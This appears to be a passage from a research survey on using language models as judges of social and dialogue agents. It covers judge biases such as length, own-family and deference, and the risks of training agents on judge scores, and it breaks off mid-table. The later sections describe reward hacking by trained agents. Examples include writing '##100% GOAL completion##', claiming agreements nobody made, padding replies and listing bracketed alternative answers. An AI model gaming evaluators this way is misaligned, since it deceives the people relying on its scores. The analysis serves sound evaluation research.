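A measure that sounds concrete can still depend a lot on the judge's interpretation. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same rubric and the same 242 customer-service conversations. One measure, confirmation precision, falls when the agent asks customers to confirm things unnecessarily. On one set of 40 retail conversations, GPT-4.1's average for this measure was about twice the human average and GPT-5's was about half of it, a nearly fourfold difference. The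 two models presumably differed in which confirmations they counted as necessary.

The two judges can also agree with each other but disagree with people. On one set of telecom conversations, the three human annotators gave the agent average scores of 0.98, 0.87 and 0.88 for the safety of its irreversible actions. The published ratios imply that GPT-4.1 gave it about 0.18 and GPT-5 about 0.16. If the humans were right, checking one judge against the other would not have revealed that both were wrong.

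Annotators can disagree even when they are counting. On another set of telecom conversations, the annotators counted how many turns the agent took to recover after mishearing a customer, and their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. They may have had different ideas of when a recovery begins and ends. Some of their averages for recall, the share of relevant cases found, are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion, so they may not always have applied the rubric as intended.

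On some measures, such as the efficient use of turns, the judges' average scores were much closer to the humans'. But Singh and colleagues compare only averages over whole sets of conversations, so the judges may still have disagreed with the humans about individual conversations.

### What checkable scores leave out

An agent can avoid privacy violations by saying little. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest privacy violation rate of the six models that YS and colleagues tested, at 1.5%, compared with 10.6% for GPT-5-nano. But the agents exchanged only about four messages in a DeepSeek-R1 conversation, compared with 46 in a GPT-5-nano conversation. To keep agents from scoring well by staying silent, the researchers combine the four measures in a geometric mean, which is zero if any measure is zero. An agent that never asks for anything scores zero on inquiry and therefore zero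 overall, although this method works only for qualities that someone has thought to measure.

A model can also win by playing poorly. In Insider, one of the games in *SocialGym*, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a word and then tries to identify the player who secretly knew it. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, ranked first. Its questions were so unhelpful that the insider usually had to name the word, which made the insider easy to identify.

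Whoever writes a game's rules also chooses what counts as success. In Bargaining, two players repeatedly split ten tokens, and both get nothing if one rejects the other's offer. The player with more tokens wins, so rejecting a low offer can help a player win. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted only 22% and won 76%. Outside a game, many people would rather have four tokens than none, even if the other person gets six.

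Much of what SOTOPIA tries to measure has no result that a program could check, such as whether an apology sounded sincere or whether two friends settled an argument without resentment. A list of items also covers only the failures its writers expected. The seller could protect both of his secrets by falsely telling the buyer that someone else has offered $95 for the chair. He would still pass both questions about what he revealed, and only a broader question about his conduct would give the judge a reason to mention the lie.

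## Preference for a style over the conversation itself

A broad question can help a judge catch a lie that no checklist mentions, but it also lets the judge reward how people talk instead of what happens between them. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) tested this on casual group chats in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*. Their language-model judges nearly always preferred the chats written by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, while human readers liked chats by three other models about as much as GPT-5.1's.

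### Three people chatting

Six models each wrote chats on ten topics, such as embarrassing stories, hobbies and an imaginary heist. In each chat, a single model played all three people, switching character from turn to turn. Each chat had 12 turns, and the models were told to use at most 20 words per turn, with natural fillers and slang.

Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, they picked the more natural chat, the more engaging one and the one they preferred overall, or declared a tie. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B acted as judges and answered the same questions. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a chat won if the model picked it both times or in most of three runs. The judges' prompt included instructions to give brief reasons first, not to be swayed by length, and to consider a tie if the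 chats were close.

The table shows how often each model's chats won on overall preference.

| Author of the chats | Tokens per turn | Humans | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.0 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
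| Qwen 3 30B | 17.9 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

The contrast between 100% and 44% for GPT-5.1 is a little misleading because a tie counts as a win for neither chat. The human win rates average 39%, so 44% is above average. If GPT-5.1 tied as often as the other models, it won about 56% of the comparisons that had a winner. Still, the humans put the top four models within two points, while the judges spread them over 46 to 84 points.

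The model judges agreed with humans at a kappa of only 0.11 to 0.18. Humans agreed with each other at 0.29, and the model judges agreed with each other at 0.68. So the model judges have similar tastes, which people share only slightly.

The paper gives the number of comparisons as both 319 and 150. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 150 comparisons over ten topics. The agreement rates also fit 150. Llama's 46.0% is 69 out of 150, and no whole number divided by 319 rounds to 46.0%. The 319 is probably the number of individual human ratings, about two per comparison.

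### Four tendencies that are easy to confuse

At least four tendencies could separate the judges from the humans:

- Length bias: the judge prefers the longer of two equally good texts.
- Own-family preference: the judge rates text from related models more highly than other judges rate the same text.
- Assistant-style preference: the judge favours the manner of a helpful chatbot, with complete and well-explained sentences, even where people would be brief or interrupt each other.
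- Reluctance to declare ties: the judge names a winner where people see no real difference.

GPT-5.1 could benefit from all of the first three when GPT-5.2 is the judge, because GPT-5.1 wrote the longest turns, comes from the same family as the judge and normally works as an assistant.

Own-family preference is easy to mismeasure. The obvious method is to check whether a judge prefers its own family's text to other text, but a judge from a strong family will do that even if it is perfectly fair. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare answers to general questions, for a total of 9,312 judgments. By the obvious method, Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16 points and Yi not at all. These figures had a correlation of 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. A better method keeps the text the same and changes the judge:

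own-family preference = support from the judge in the same family − average support from the other judges

All four families then favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for length and for human opinions of the answers. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other families' text, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

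In the group chats, Gemini 3 Flash gave Gemini 3 Pro a win rate of 84%, against an average of 55% from the other two judges, a difference of 29 points. By the same formula, the difference is 9 points for GPT-5.2 judging GPT-5.1 and 6 points for Llama judging itself. With 50 comparisons per model, only Gemini's difference is clearly more than noise. Samanta and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 clearly favours its own family and that Llama doesn't, but on this measure the two are hard to tell apart. GPT-5.1 won 86% and 96% of its comparisons with judges from other companies, so own-family preference can explain only a small part of its success, and GPT-5.2 had little room to show a larger preference.

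Own-family preference does appear elsewhere. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But a judge doesn't always put its own model first. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored conversations between service agents and simulated customers with complaints. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a slightly higher average than itself, 3.65 against 3.58 out of 5. GPT-5 may still have favoured itself, because these averages don't show how other judges would have scored the same conversations.

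In the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4 was the judge and overrated Llama-2's believability by more than twice as much as its own. This doesn't rule out a preference for its own model family, because agents near the top of a scale have less room to be overrated.

### Is it the length?

Group chats with longer turns won more often with all three judges. In a linear fit, turn length accounts for 51% to 94% of the variation in a judge's win rates, compared with about 40% for human win rates. The slopes differ more, with each extra token per turn associated with 5.2 to 5.8 more points of win rate among the judges and 1.6 more among humans.

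These lines are based on only six models, and GPT-5.1's turns are much longer than the others'. Without GPT-5.1, length still accounts for 97% of the variation for the Llama judge, but only 26% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS and Gemini 3 Pro wrote turns of almost the same length, yet Gemini 3 Flash gave them win rates of 12% and 84%.

A preference for longer text is also not a bias if people share it. In *MTalk-Bench*, human raters favoured longer spoken replies by 12.9% and language-model judges by 17.3%, which leaves a bias of 4.4 points. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length on MT-Bench, so the size of the bias probably depends on the kind of text.

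Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate length from other features of assistant style, such as formality. They didn't compare a chat with a copy padded with words that add nothing, which would isolate length.

### Replacing a speaker and shuffling the lines

Two experiments changed the conversations in other ways. In the first, two Llama agents chatted with one GPT-5.1 agent. This mixed group might score lower than three Llama agents if the judges mainly rewarded consistent conversation, but it should score higher if they favored GPT-5.1's writing style.

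In the second experiment, the researchers randomly shuffled the lines of GPT-5.1's chats, so a reply could come before the question it answered. The judges then compared these chats with Qwen 3's unshuffled chats. Each experiment used ten topics. The human counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group against all Llama | 10 to 0 | 10 to 0 | 9 to 8, with 7 ties |
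| Mixed group against all GPT-5.1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 8, with 5 ties |
| Shuffled GPT-5.1 against orderly Qwen 3 | 10 to 0 | 10 to 0 | – |

The judge preferred a group with one GPT-5.1 speaker to an all-Llama group every time. This looks like a bias toward GPT-5.1's style because human raters saw no clear difference in either comparison. The judge's verdicts alone wouldn't show a bias, since a judge that correctly found GPT-5.1's lines better would give the same verdicts.

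But there are few of those ratings. Only 17 human verdicts named a winner between the mixed group and the Llama group, so the true share of people who prefer the mixed group could be anywhere from about 31% to 74%. Ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate as low as 72%. The second judge adds less evidence than it seems to, because the judges tend to agree with each other anyway. Samanta and colleagues also describe the judges' ranking as proportional to the share of GPT-5.1 lines, but a ranking of three mixtures can show only their order.

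The shuffling result is more striking but harder to interpret. Qwen 3's chats were the least popular with the humans and with two of the three judges, so the test compares a shuffled version of the judges' favourite with one of the weakest alternatives. No humans were asked to read the shuffled chats, and some might have preferred them too, since a shuffled chat about hobbies makes more sense than a shuffled negotiation, where the seller might accept an offer before the buyer makes it.

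The obvious control would be to compare each GPT-5.1 chat with a shuffled copy of itself. If the judges always picked the original, they would be noticing the order but giving it less weight than the difference between GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3. They do seem to notice some structural faults. *Style over Substance*, another version of the study, reports that judges can detect extreme topic drift.

The experiments show that these judges will accept a badly broken conversation if they prefer its writing strongly enough. They don't show that the judges ignore the order of a conversation, and they don't identify which feature of GPT-5.1's writing the judges prefer.

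### Ties and disagreement among people

Ties account for part of the judges' low agreement with humans. Humans declared a tie in 21% of comparisons, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash never did and Llama did once. A judge that never declares a tie can't agree with humans on more than 79% of these comparisons. Leaving out the comparisons that humans called ties raises the judges' agreement from 46–49% to about 58–62%.

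The judges' lower figures are 7 to 10 points better than chance. A coin toss, like the judges, can't match a tie, so it would agree with the humans on only about 40% of all comparisons. Samanta and colleagues describe these figures as no better than chance because they count a coin toss as right half the time.

Scoring by the majority of three runs may also hide some ties, because it could produce a winner even if the judge's verdict changed when the two texts were swapped.

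A more serious objection is that the humans agreed so little with each other. Their kappa of 0.29 means that two students gave the same answer on roughly 54% of comparisons. As with correlations, though, the ceiling for a judge is higher than the agreement between two people. It is roughly the square root of their kappa, √0.29 = 0.54, although this is exact only for two equally common answers and is a rough guide when there are ties. The judges' kappas of 0.11 to 0.18 are far below that ceiling, even allowing for an error of about 0.13 either way with 150 comparisons. Without the ties, they would be about 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low, so neither ties nor disagreement among people can explain most of the shortfall.

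### A study in which judges did well

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports a much better result. A simulated user with a particular personality, such as anxious or disagreeable, booked a hotel or restaurant with an assistant. The assistant knew nothing about the user's personality, tried to adapt to what the user said, or got a label naming the trait. The judges compared two such dialogues and picked the assistant that would satisfy the user more. Two people rated each of 175 pairs by the same criteria.

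| | Group chats | Booking dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the two texts in a pair | Two different models | The same model |
| Judges | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5-mini |
| Ties declared by humans | 21% | 22% |
| Ties declared by judges | 0% to 0.2% | 0.6% and 7.4% |
| Kappa between humans | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Kappa between judges and humans | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.34 |
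| Agreement between judges and humans without ties | about 58% to 62% | 76.3% |

Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with each other on 65.1% of the booking dialogues, less than the 76.3% on which they agreed with the judges. The kappa between annotators was 0.304, which limits the expected kappa between any judge and the annotators to about 0.55. The judges reached 0.525. When both judges picked the same dialogue in a pair, their choice matched the human one 83.2% of the time.

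The judges did worse on the group chats even though the people who rated those chats agreed with each other more, so noisier human ratings can't explain the result. The judges in both studies were reluctant to declare ties, so that can't explain it either. Two other differences between the studies seem more important.

In the booking study, both dialogues in a pair come from the same model, so a judge's preference for the way GPT models write can't decide between two dialogues by GPT-4o. In the group chats, the two texts always come from different models, and a preference for one model's writing can decide every comparison.

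The studies also test different things. The booking criteria include helpfulness, clarity and responsiveness, which developers train assistants to provide. A judge that prefers an assistant's style would often be right about them by default. The same style can sound stilted among three friends swapping embarrassing stories. In one example from Samanta and colleagues, people preferred a short, interrupted exchange, while the judge preferred a wordy monologue.

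The judges and the number of speakers also differ, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. A researcher could find out by having one model write pairs of group chats under different instructions and giving them to both sets of judges. Until then, a judge's preference between two versions of the same model deserves more trust than its preference between two different models, as long as the versions still write in a similar style.

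Judges don't always prefer text written by a model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* compared scripted replies in a negotiation exercise with replies from a small Llama 3 model. Both the 38 human participants and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually preferred the scripted replies, and their preferences correlated at 0.66 across turns. The researchers had trained the Llama model on 90 scripted conversations, which may have removed much of its usual assistant style.

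The same judge did badly when it rated model-written replies one at a time. Its scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings for the scripted replies, but 0.00 for the model-written ones. Adding six rated examples to the prompt raised the correlation for model-written replies to 0.66. Those examples came from the same conversation, so they may help less with a new one.

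In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), model judges rated GPT-4.1's debate speeches higher than those of expert human debaters. That could be a bias, or GPT-4.1's speeches could be better. The evidence of bias is stronger where a text has qualities that can be checked. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

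### Who is speaking, and who agrees

A judge may also respond to the speakers themselves. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, asked four models to judge the same claim in two forms. In one, the model had to say whether a statement was correct. In the other, a speaker made the claim in a conversation, and the model had to say whether the speaker was correct. The researchers measured how far the change of form made a model more agreeable:

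deference = change in accuracy on correct claims − change in accuracy on incorrect claims

A model that agrees more readily with speakers judges more correct claims accurately but also mistakenly accepts more incorrect ones, so its average accuracy may stay the same while its deference score rises. Across ten sets of questions, the deference score was -1 for GPT-4o, 9 for GPT-4o-mini, 30 for Gemma 3 12B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

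The scores were much higher on 280 real arguments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. GPT-4o's rose to 58 and Gemma's to 86. When one of the people in the argument made the judgment, Gemma endorsed correct judgments 31 points more often and rejected incorrect ones 55 points less often. The correct answers are uncertain, because the researchers took the verdict on the person who posted from the most popular reply and assumed the opposite verdict for the other person. But whichever answer is right, a model is unreliable if its verdict on the same judgment depends on who voices it.

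Names made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini on general-knowledge questions, the deference score started at 28. Names that suggested a gender or an ethnic background, such as Jane or Soroush, and other neutral labels moved it by about 5 points at most, but calling the speaker "LLM" instead of "User" lowered it by 17.7 points. SOTOPIA gives every agent a human name, so this effect shouldn't make its judge score the agents differently. The verdict might well change if a transcript labeled one speaker as an AI and the other as a person.

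These results concern whether a speaker is right, not how well someone handled a conversation. Evidence on other traits of speakers is even less direct:

- Names and pronouns: *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) varies them in written profiles of people, not in transcripts.
- Dialect: *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias when models associated traits with dialect speakers or made decisions about them. Saying outright that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing text in dialect did. The models weren't scoring conversations.
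- Order of speakers: *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last. That model is long out of date, and a debate has a fixed order of speeches that most conversations lack.

Apparent consensus might also sway a judge. *The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) analysed 22,500 records of models working on factual, coding and conversational tasks under pressure from simulated peers. A judge from a different model family rated how well each model had supported its answer. In about 9% of records, the judge gave a high rating even though the answer was wrong. Such ratings were much more common when the record carried a label such as "social conformity".

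That association is partly built into the method. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the labels after seeing the whole record, including the judge's rating and whether the answer was right. One of the labels was "evaluator capture", the paper's name for the failure the labels were supposed to predict. The study also didn't vary the signs of agreement while keeping the rest of the record the same, so it can't show that consensus caused the high ratings. Shehata and Li leave open whether the same thing happens in more subjective tasks.

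No published test seems to change only the politeness of a social transcript and check whether its scores change. A researcher could easily run one by taking an episode in which the buyer pays $85 for the chair, making the buyer's lines warmer or colder without changing the price, and having the judge score goal completion again. If the score changed, the judge would be scoring something other than the goal. The same method would work for names, dialect, or an added neighbour who walks past and says that everyone thinks $85 is a bargain.

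## Training on a judge's scores and checking them with other judges

Researchers now often train models on a judge's scores. The model produces many conversations or replies, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works as long as a higher score means a better conversation. When the score rises but the quality doesn't, researchers call it reward hacking. For example, if warmer lines raise a buyer's goal score while the price stays the same, a model trained on those scores may learn to be warm instead of to bargain.

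### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Suppose a judge wrongly adds a point to goal completion whenever a buyer ends by saying how pleased both sides must be. If 2% of the buyers in a test do this, the error raises the average score by 0.02 and barely affects the judge's correlation with human ratings. But a model trained on the judge's scores gets an extra point for every such ending, so it produces more of them. Once 80% of its conversations end that way, the same error adds 0.8 points to the average. Checking the judge on the original conversations wouldn't have revealed this increase, because training changed how the conversations end.

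Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm than persistent ones. If the judge adds an extra point to conversations at random, no behaviour reliably raises the score, so the model has nothing to learn from the error. Training picks up persistent errors, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove them.

Training also gives the judge a harder task. A test often compares agents that differ a lot, while training usually compares several attempts by the same model. If the judge's errors are unrelated to quality and both follow bell curves, the real advantage of a high-scoring conversation is on average:

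real advantage = advantage in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

Suppose the judge's errors have a variance of 1. Among very different agents, quality might have a variance of 4, so a conversation that scores two points above average would be expected to be 1.6 points better. Among attempts by one model, quality might have a variance of only 0.5, so the same two-point lead would reflect 0.67 points of quality and 1.33 points of error. The errors may also vary less when one model writes every conversation, so the real loss could be smaller.

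### A small model that GPT-4 overrated

In 2024, *SOTOPIA-π* tried to bring Mistral-7B, a small open model, up to GPT-4's level. GPT-4 generated 100 new social tasks for each round of training, and agents held ten conversations on each task, playing different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated how well each agent had reached its goal, and Mistral learned from the highly rated conversations, first those between GPT-4 agents (behaviour cloning) and then its own.

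GPT-4 and human raters scored the result on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 playing the partner.

| Agent | Goal completion, GPT-4's score | Goal completion, human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B after both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

The small model was 0.18 points behind by GPT-4's scores and 0.96 points behind by the human scores, so GPT-4's scores missed about four-fifths of the difference. GPT-4 gave the two agents the same average, 7.62, across all 90 scenarios. The researchers didn't collect human ratings for the full set because of the cost, so nobody knows how large a difference human raters would have found.

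Human raters scored the trained model 2.05 points higher than the original Mistral on believability and 1.91 points higher on relationship. Their overall scores also imply a gain of about 1.35 points on goal completion.

Part of the 1.42-point gap may not come from training, because GPT-4 already overrated weaker agents more than strong ones in 2023. But the gap also widened as the same small model was trained, which is better evidence that training contributes to it. This probably happens in two ways. Training on conversations that GPT-4 rated highly favours whatever GPT-4 overrates, and training on GPT-4's own conversations teaches the small model GPT-4's manner, which GPT-4 may rate highly as a judge. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

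### The case that nothing was exploited

Yu and colleagues trained their Sotopia-RL agent on rewards for individual remarks. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rated how much each remark had contributed to the outcome:

reward for a remark = outcome score × importance of the remark

Each remark's importance runs from 0 to 1. If a buyer scores 9 for goal completion, an offer to collect the chair today might have an importance of 1 and get a reward of 9, while a comment on the weather gets 0. The researchers calculated rewards for relationship and knowledge in the same way, then rescaled the three rewards and averaged them. A small Qwen model then learned to predict the reward from the conversation so far, and another copy learned to write remarks with a high predicted reward.

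To check GPT-4o's ratings, four people rated the remarks in 20 dialogues. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other on average, and at 0.71 with GPT-4o's. The agreement with GPT-4o is respectable, but it was measured on existing dialogues and may not hold for the new kinds of remark that training might produce.

On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o gave the trained agent 7.81 for goal completion. A version rewarded only for its goal got 7.21, and the behaviour-cloned model that both started from got 6.76. GPT-4o had supplied the training rewards as well as these scores, so Yu and colleagues ask whether the gains could come from reward hacking. They argue that they don't, roughly as follows:

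1. The gains also appear when other models judge the conversations or play the partner.
2. Gains from exploiting one judge or one partner wouldn't carry over to others.
3. So the gains don't come from exploitation.

The table gives the goal scores from all five judges.

| Judge | Starting model | Goal reward only | Sotopia-RL | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 1.05 |
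| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.86 |

The judges' scores support the first premise well. Every judge's scores show a gain, and two judges' scores show a larger gain than GPT-4o's. If the agent had mainly learned quirks specific to GPT-4o, the other judges' scores should have shown smaller gains.

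The results with other partners are less consistent. The gain over the starting model is 1.48 points when GPT-4o plays the partner, but only 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. The 0.17 gain could easily be noise, since the paper gives both 7.17 and 7.39 for what seems to be the same agent with the same partner and judge. GPT-4o judged all of these conversations, so changing the partner doesn't test whether the agent exploits the judge.

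### Errors that judges share

The second premise is true of errors that only one judge makes, but not of errors that many judges share. There is good reason to think shared errors exist, because the judges in the study of group chats agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68) far more than they agreed with people. An agent that learns to write in a style all judges overrate will score well with all of them.

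Yu and colleagues had human annotators score 28 conversations per method on the hard scenarios. Two annotators scored each conversation, without knowing which method had produced which agent.

| Agent | GPT-4o | Humans | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

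Between the first two agents, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.37 points and the human score by 0.39, so GPT-4o's estimate of the improvement is about right. Between the last two, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.60 and the other four judges' scores by 0.56 to 0.90, but the human score rises by only 0.09. If the human figure is accurate, all five judges greatly overestimate the second improvement.

But 28 conversations are too few to measure the gain in human scores precisely. If those scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for the 0.09-point gain runs from about -1.0 to 1.1, which includes both zero and the 0.60-point gain in GPT-4o's scores. A reliable test of a 0.60-point gain would need about 175 conversations per agent. The GPT-4o averages also seem to come from the full set of hard conversations, so some of the gap may be due to which conversations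 the humans read. The human ratings therefore neither prove that the judges overrated the improvement nor confirm Yu and colleagues' claim that the improvements extend to human evaluation.

The correlations with human scores could be falsely reassuring here. GPT-4o's scores correlate best with human scores for the agent it overrates most. Scoring every conversation too high by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation, so the correlation can rise even while the judge becomes more generous.

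The judges may share a preference for longer remarks. The Sotopia-RL agent used 77 words per remark on average, compared with 52 for the goal-only version and 37 for the starting model. Yu and colleagues present this as a good sign, because trained agents sometimes end up giving short stock replies. Longer remarks may well contain better arguments. But group chats with longer turns also won more often with every judge, so length could have raised the scores by itself. Having the judges and some human raters score shortened versions of the same remarks would help show whether it did.

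According to the judge's scores, training made the model worse at keeping secrets. The reward covered goals, relationships and knowledge but not secrets, and the average secrets score across all 90 scenarios fell from -0.09 to -0.61. That is equivalent to giving away a critical secret in one episode out of 16 instead of one out of 111. The average over all dimensions still rose, from 3.55 to 3.94. With double weight on one of the three rewards, the secrets score fell as low as -1.31.

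Wang and colleagues took more precautions in their work on adaptive social learning. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final scores, so the agent couldn't learn directly from the model that would evaluate it. They then had two more judges score both their method, which varies how long an agent reasons before it speaks, and GRPO, a standard training method. The table shows goal completion on the hard scenarios.

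| Judge | GRPO | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 | 0.41 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 7.00 | 7.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.44 | 8.58 | 0.14 |

All three judges prefer the new method, though they disagree about how much better it is. Wang and colleagues call the Claude and Llama results supplementary evidence because those judges lack human validation. That seems right, since the extra judges make it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-4o but leave the same gap in the argument as in Sotopia-RL. The blind human comparisons, in which annotators also preferred the new method, do more to fill that gap.

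### What exploitation looks like

Some exploits are easy to spot. Wang and colleagues saw agents write "##100% GOAL completion##" in the middle of a conversation, repeat that the task was complete, or praise both sides for a perfect discussion. Other agents opened by claiming that both sides had already agreed, or closed by summarizing an agreement that nobody had made. For example, a buyer might say "So we're agreed on $80" when the seller has agreed to nothing. A judge that skims for the outcome could mistake this for a real agreement.

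The annotators checked the final agent against a list of these tricks and found no sign of them. The check is useful, but it can only find kinds of exploit that someone has already noticed.

Wang and colleagues also found that answers grew longer during training without any improvement in strategy. They responded by multiplying the reward by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on length:

multiplier = (1 − (length − 250) / 75) / 2, kept between 0 and 1

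Not counting the reasoning before it, a reply of 175 tokens or fewer keeps its full reward, one of 250 keeps half, and one of 325 or more gets none. Without this penalty, the agent used 1,617 tokens per turn, including reasoning, instead of 647, and its goal score from GPT-4o on the hard scenarios was 7.56 instead of 7.85. This suggests that the agent had learned to write more because the training judge, unlike GPT-4o, gave higher scores for length, so a second judge could have caught the problem in this case.

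In a more extreme example, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, to write the next line of everyday conversations between two people. Another copy of the model judged each attempt by comparing it with what the person had really said. It scored how similar the meaning was and how much of the information the attempt included, for a maximum of 2 points.

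The researchers compared this with training directly on the human replies. They tried both methods with and without letting the model reason before answering. Two annotators then chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 conversations. The table also shows the log-probability each model gave to the real reply. A value closer to zero means the model predicted the reply better.

| Training | Judge's final score | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
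|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | -3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | about 1.4 | -4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | about 1.8 | -10.2 | 0% |
| Human replies | – | -1.72 | 47.25% |
| Human replies, with reasoning | – | -1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the models trained on them ended up worse than the starting model. Reasoning made the model better at whatever the training rewarded, so it helped when the target was real human speech but made the model worse when the target was the judge's score.

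The trained models wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word, confirmed details that nobody had questioned and asked needless questions. Some put several possible replies in brackets, presumably so that one of them would match. When Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the models found others.

Before they started, the researchers checked possible judges against human ratings of 50 samples. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality (whether a reply captured the speaker's intention) and 0.35 for style. With so few samples, the true correlation for intentionality could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56. The researchers dropped those two qualities and kept similarity and completeness, where the correlation was above 0.5. The models therefore exploited the two measures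 that had agreed best with the human ratings.

Opus was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers used the small Qwen model, whose scores for similarity and completeness correlated with those of Opus at more than 0.5. The evidence that Qwen agrees with human opinion therefore depends partly on its agreement with Opus, and such indirect evidence can be very weak. If Qwen's scores correlated with Opus's at 0.5, and Opus's with human ratings at 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and human ratings could be anything from -0.5 to 1.

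This judge was far weaker than the ones in the SOTOPIA studies, so its failure doesn't show that a strong judge would fail as badly. Gandhi and colleagues note that all the tricks worked less well on Opus. This partly supports the second premise of the Sotopia-RL argument, since a different and stronger judge can expose exploits that fool a weak one. It is less clear what would expose an exploit that also fools the strongest judge available.

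### Averaging different judges

A researcher can also combine several judge models into a panel. This reduces errors that differ between the judges. If K judges have the same error variance σ², and any two of them have errors that correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

Adding judges to the panel shrinks only the second part. The table shows the typical error of the panel's average score when each judge alone has a typical error of one point.

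| Correlation of errors | One judge | Three judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are worth only about one and a half independent ones, and adding more hardly helps.

Researchers can estimate ρ if they know how well the judges' scores correlate with quality (r) and with each other (c):

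ρ = (c − r²) / (1 − r²)

If two judges' scores each correlate with quality at 0.7 and their errors are independent, the scores should correlate with each other at 0.49. If the scores correlate at 0.8 instead, the errors correlate at 0.61. High agreement between judges is therefore reassuring only if they also agree well with people, since otherwise it suggests that they make the same mistakes.

The same holds when a panel supplies the training rewards. A trick that adds a point with one judge out of five adds only 0.2 to the panel's average, so training reinforces it less, but a trick that works on all five still adds the full point. In the Sotopia-RL comparison, the average of the five judges would have shown a gain of 0.72 points over the goal-only version, compared with 0.60 from GPT-4o and 0.09 from human raters.

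*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested two panels of three models with SAGE, its test of how often a judge contradicts itself. The strong panel was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the weaker one was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

| Panel | Easy pairs: best member, panel | Hard pairs: best member, panel |
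|---|---|---|
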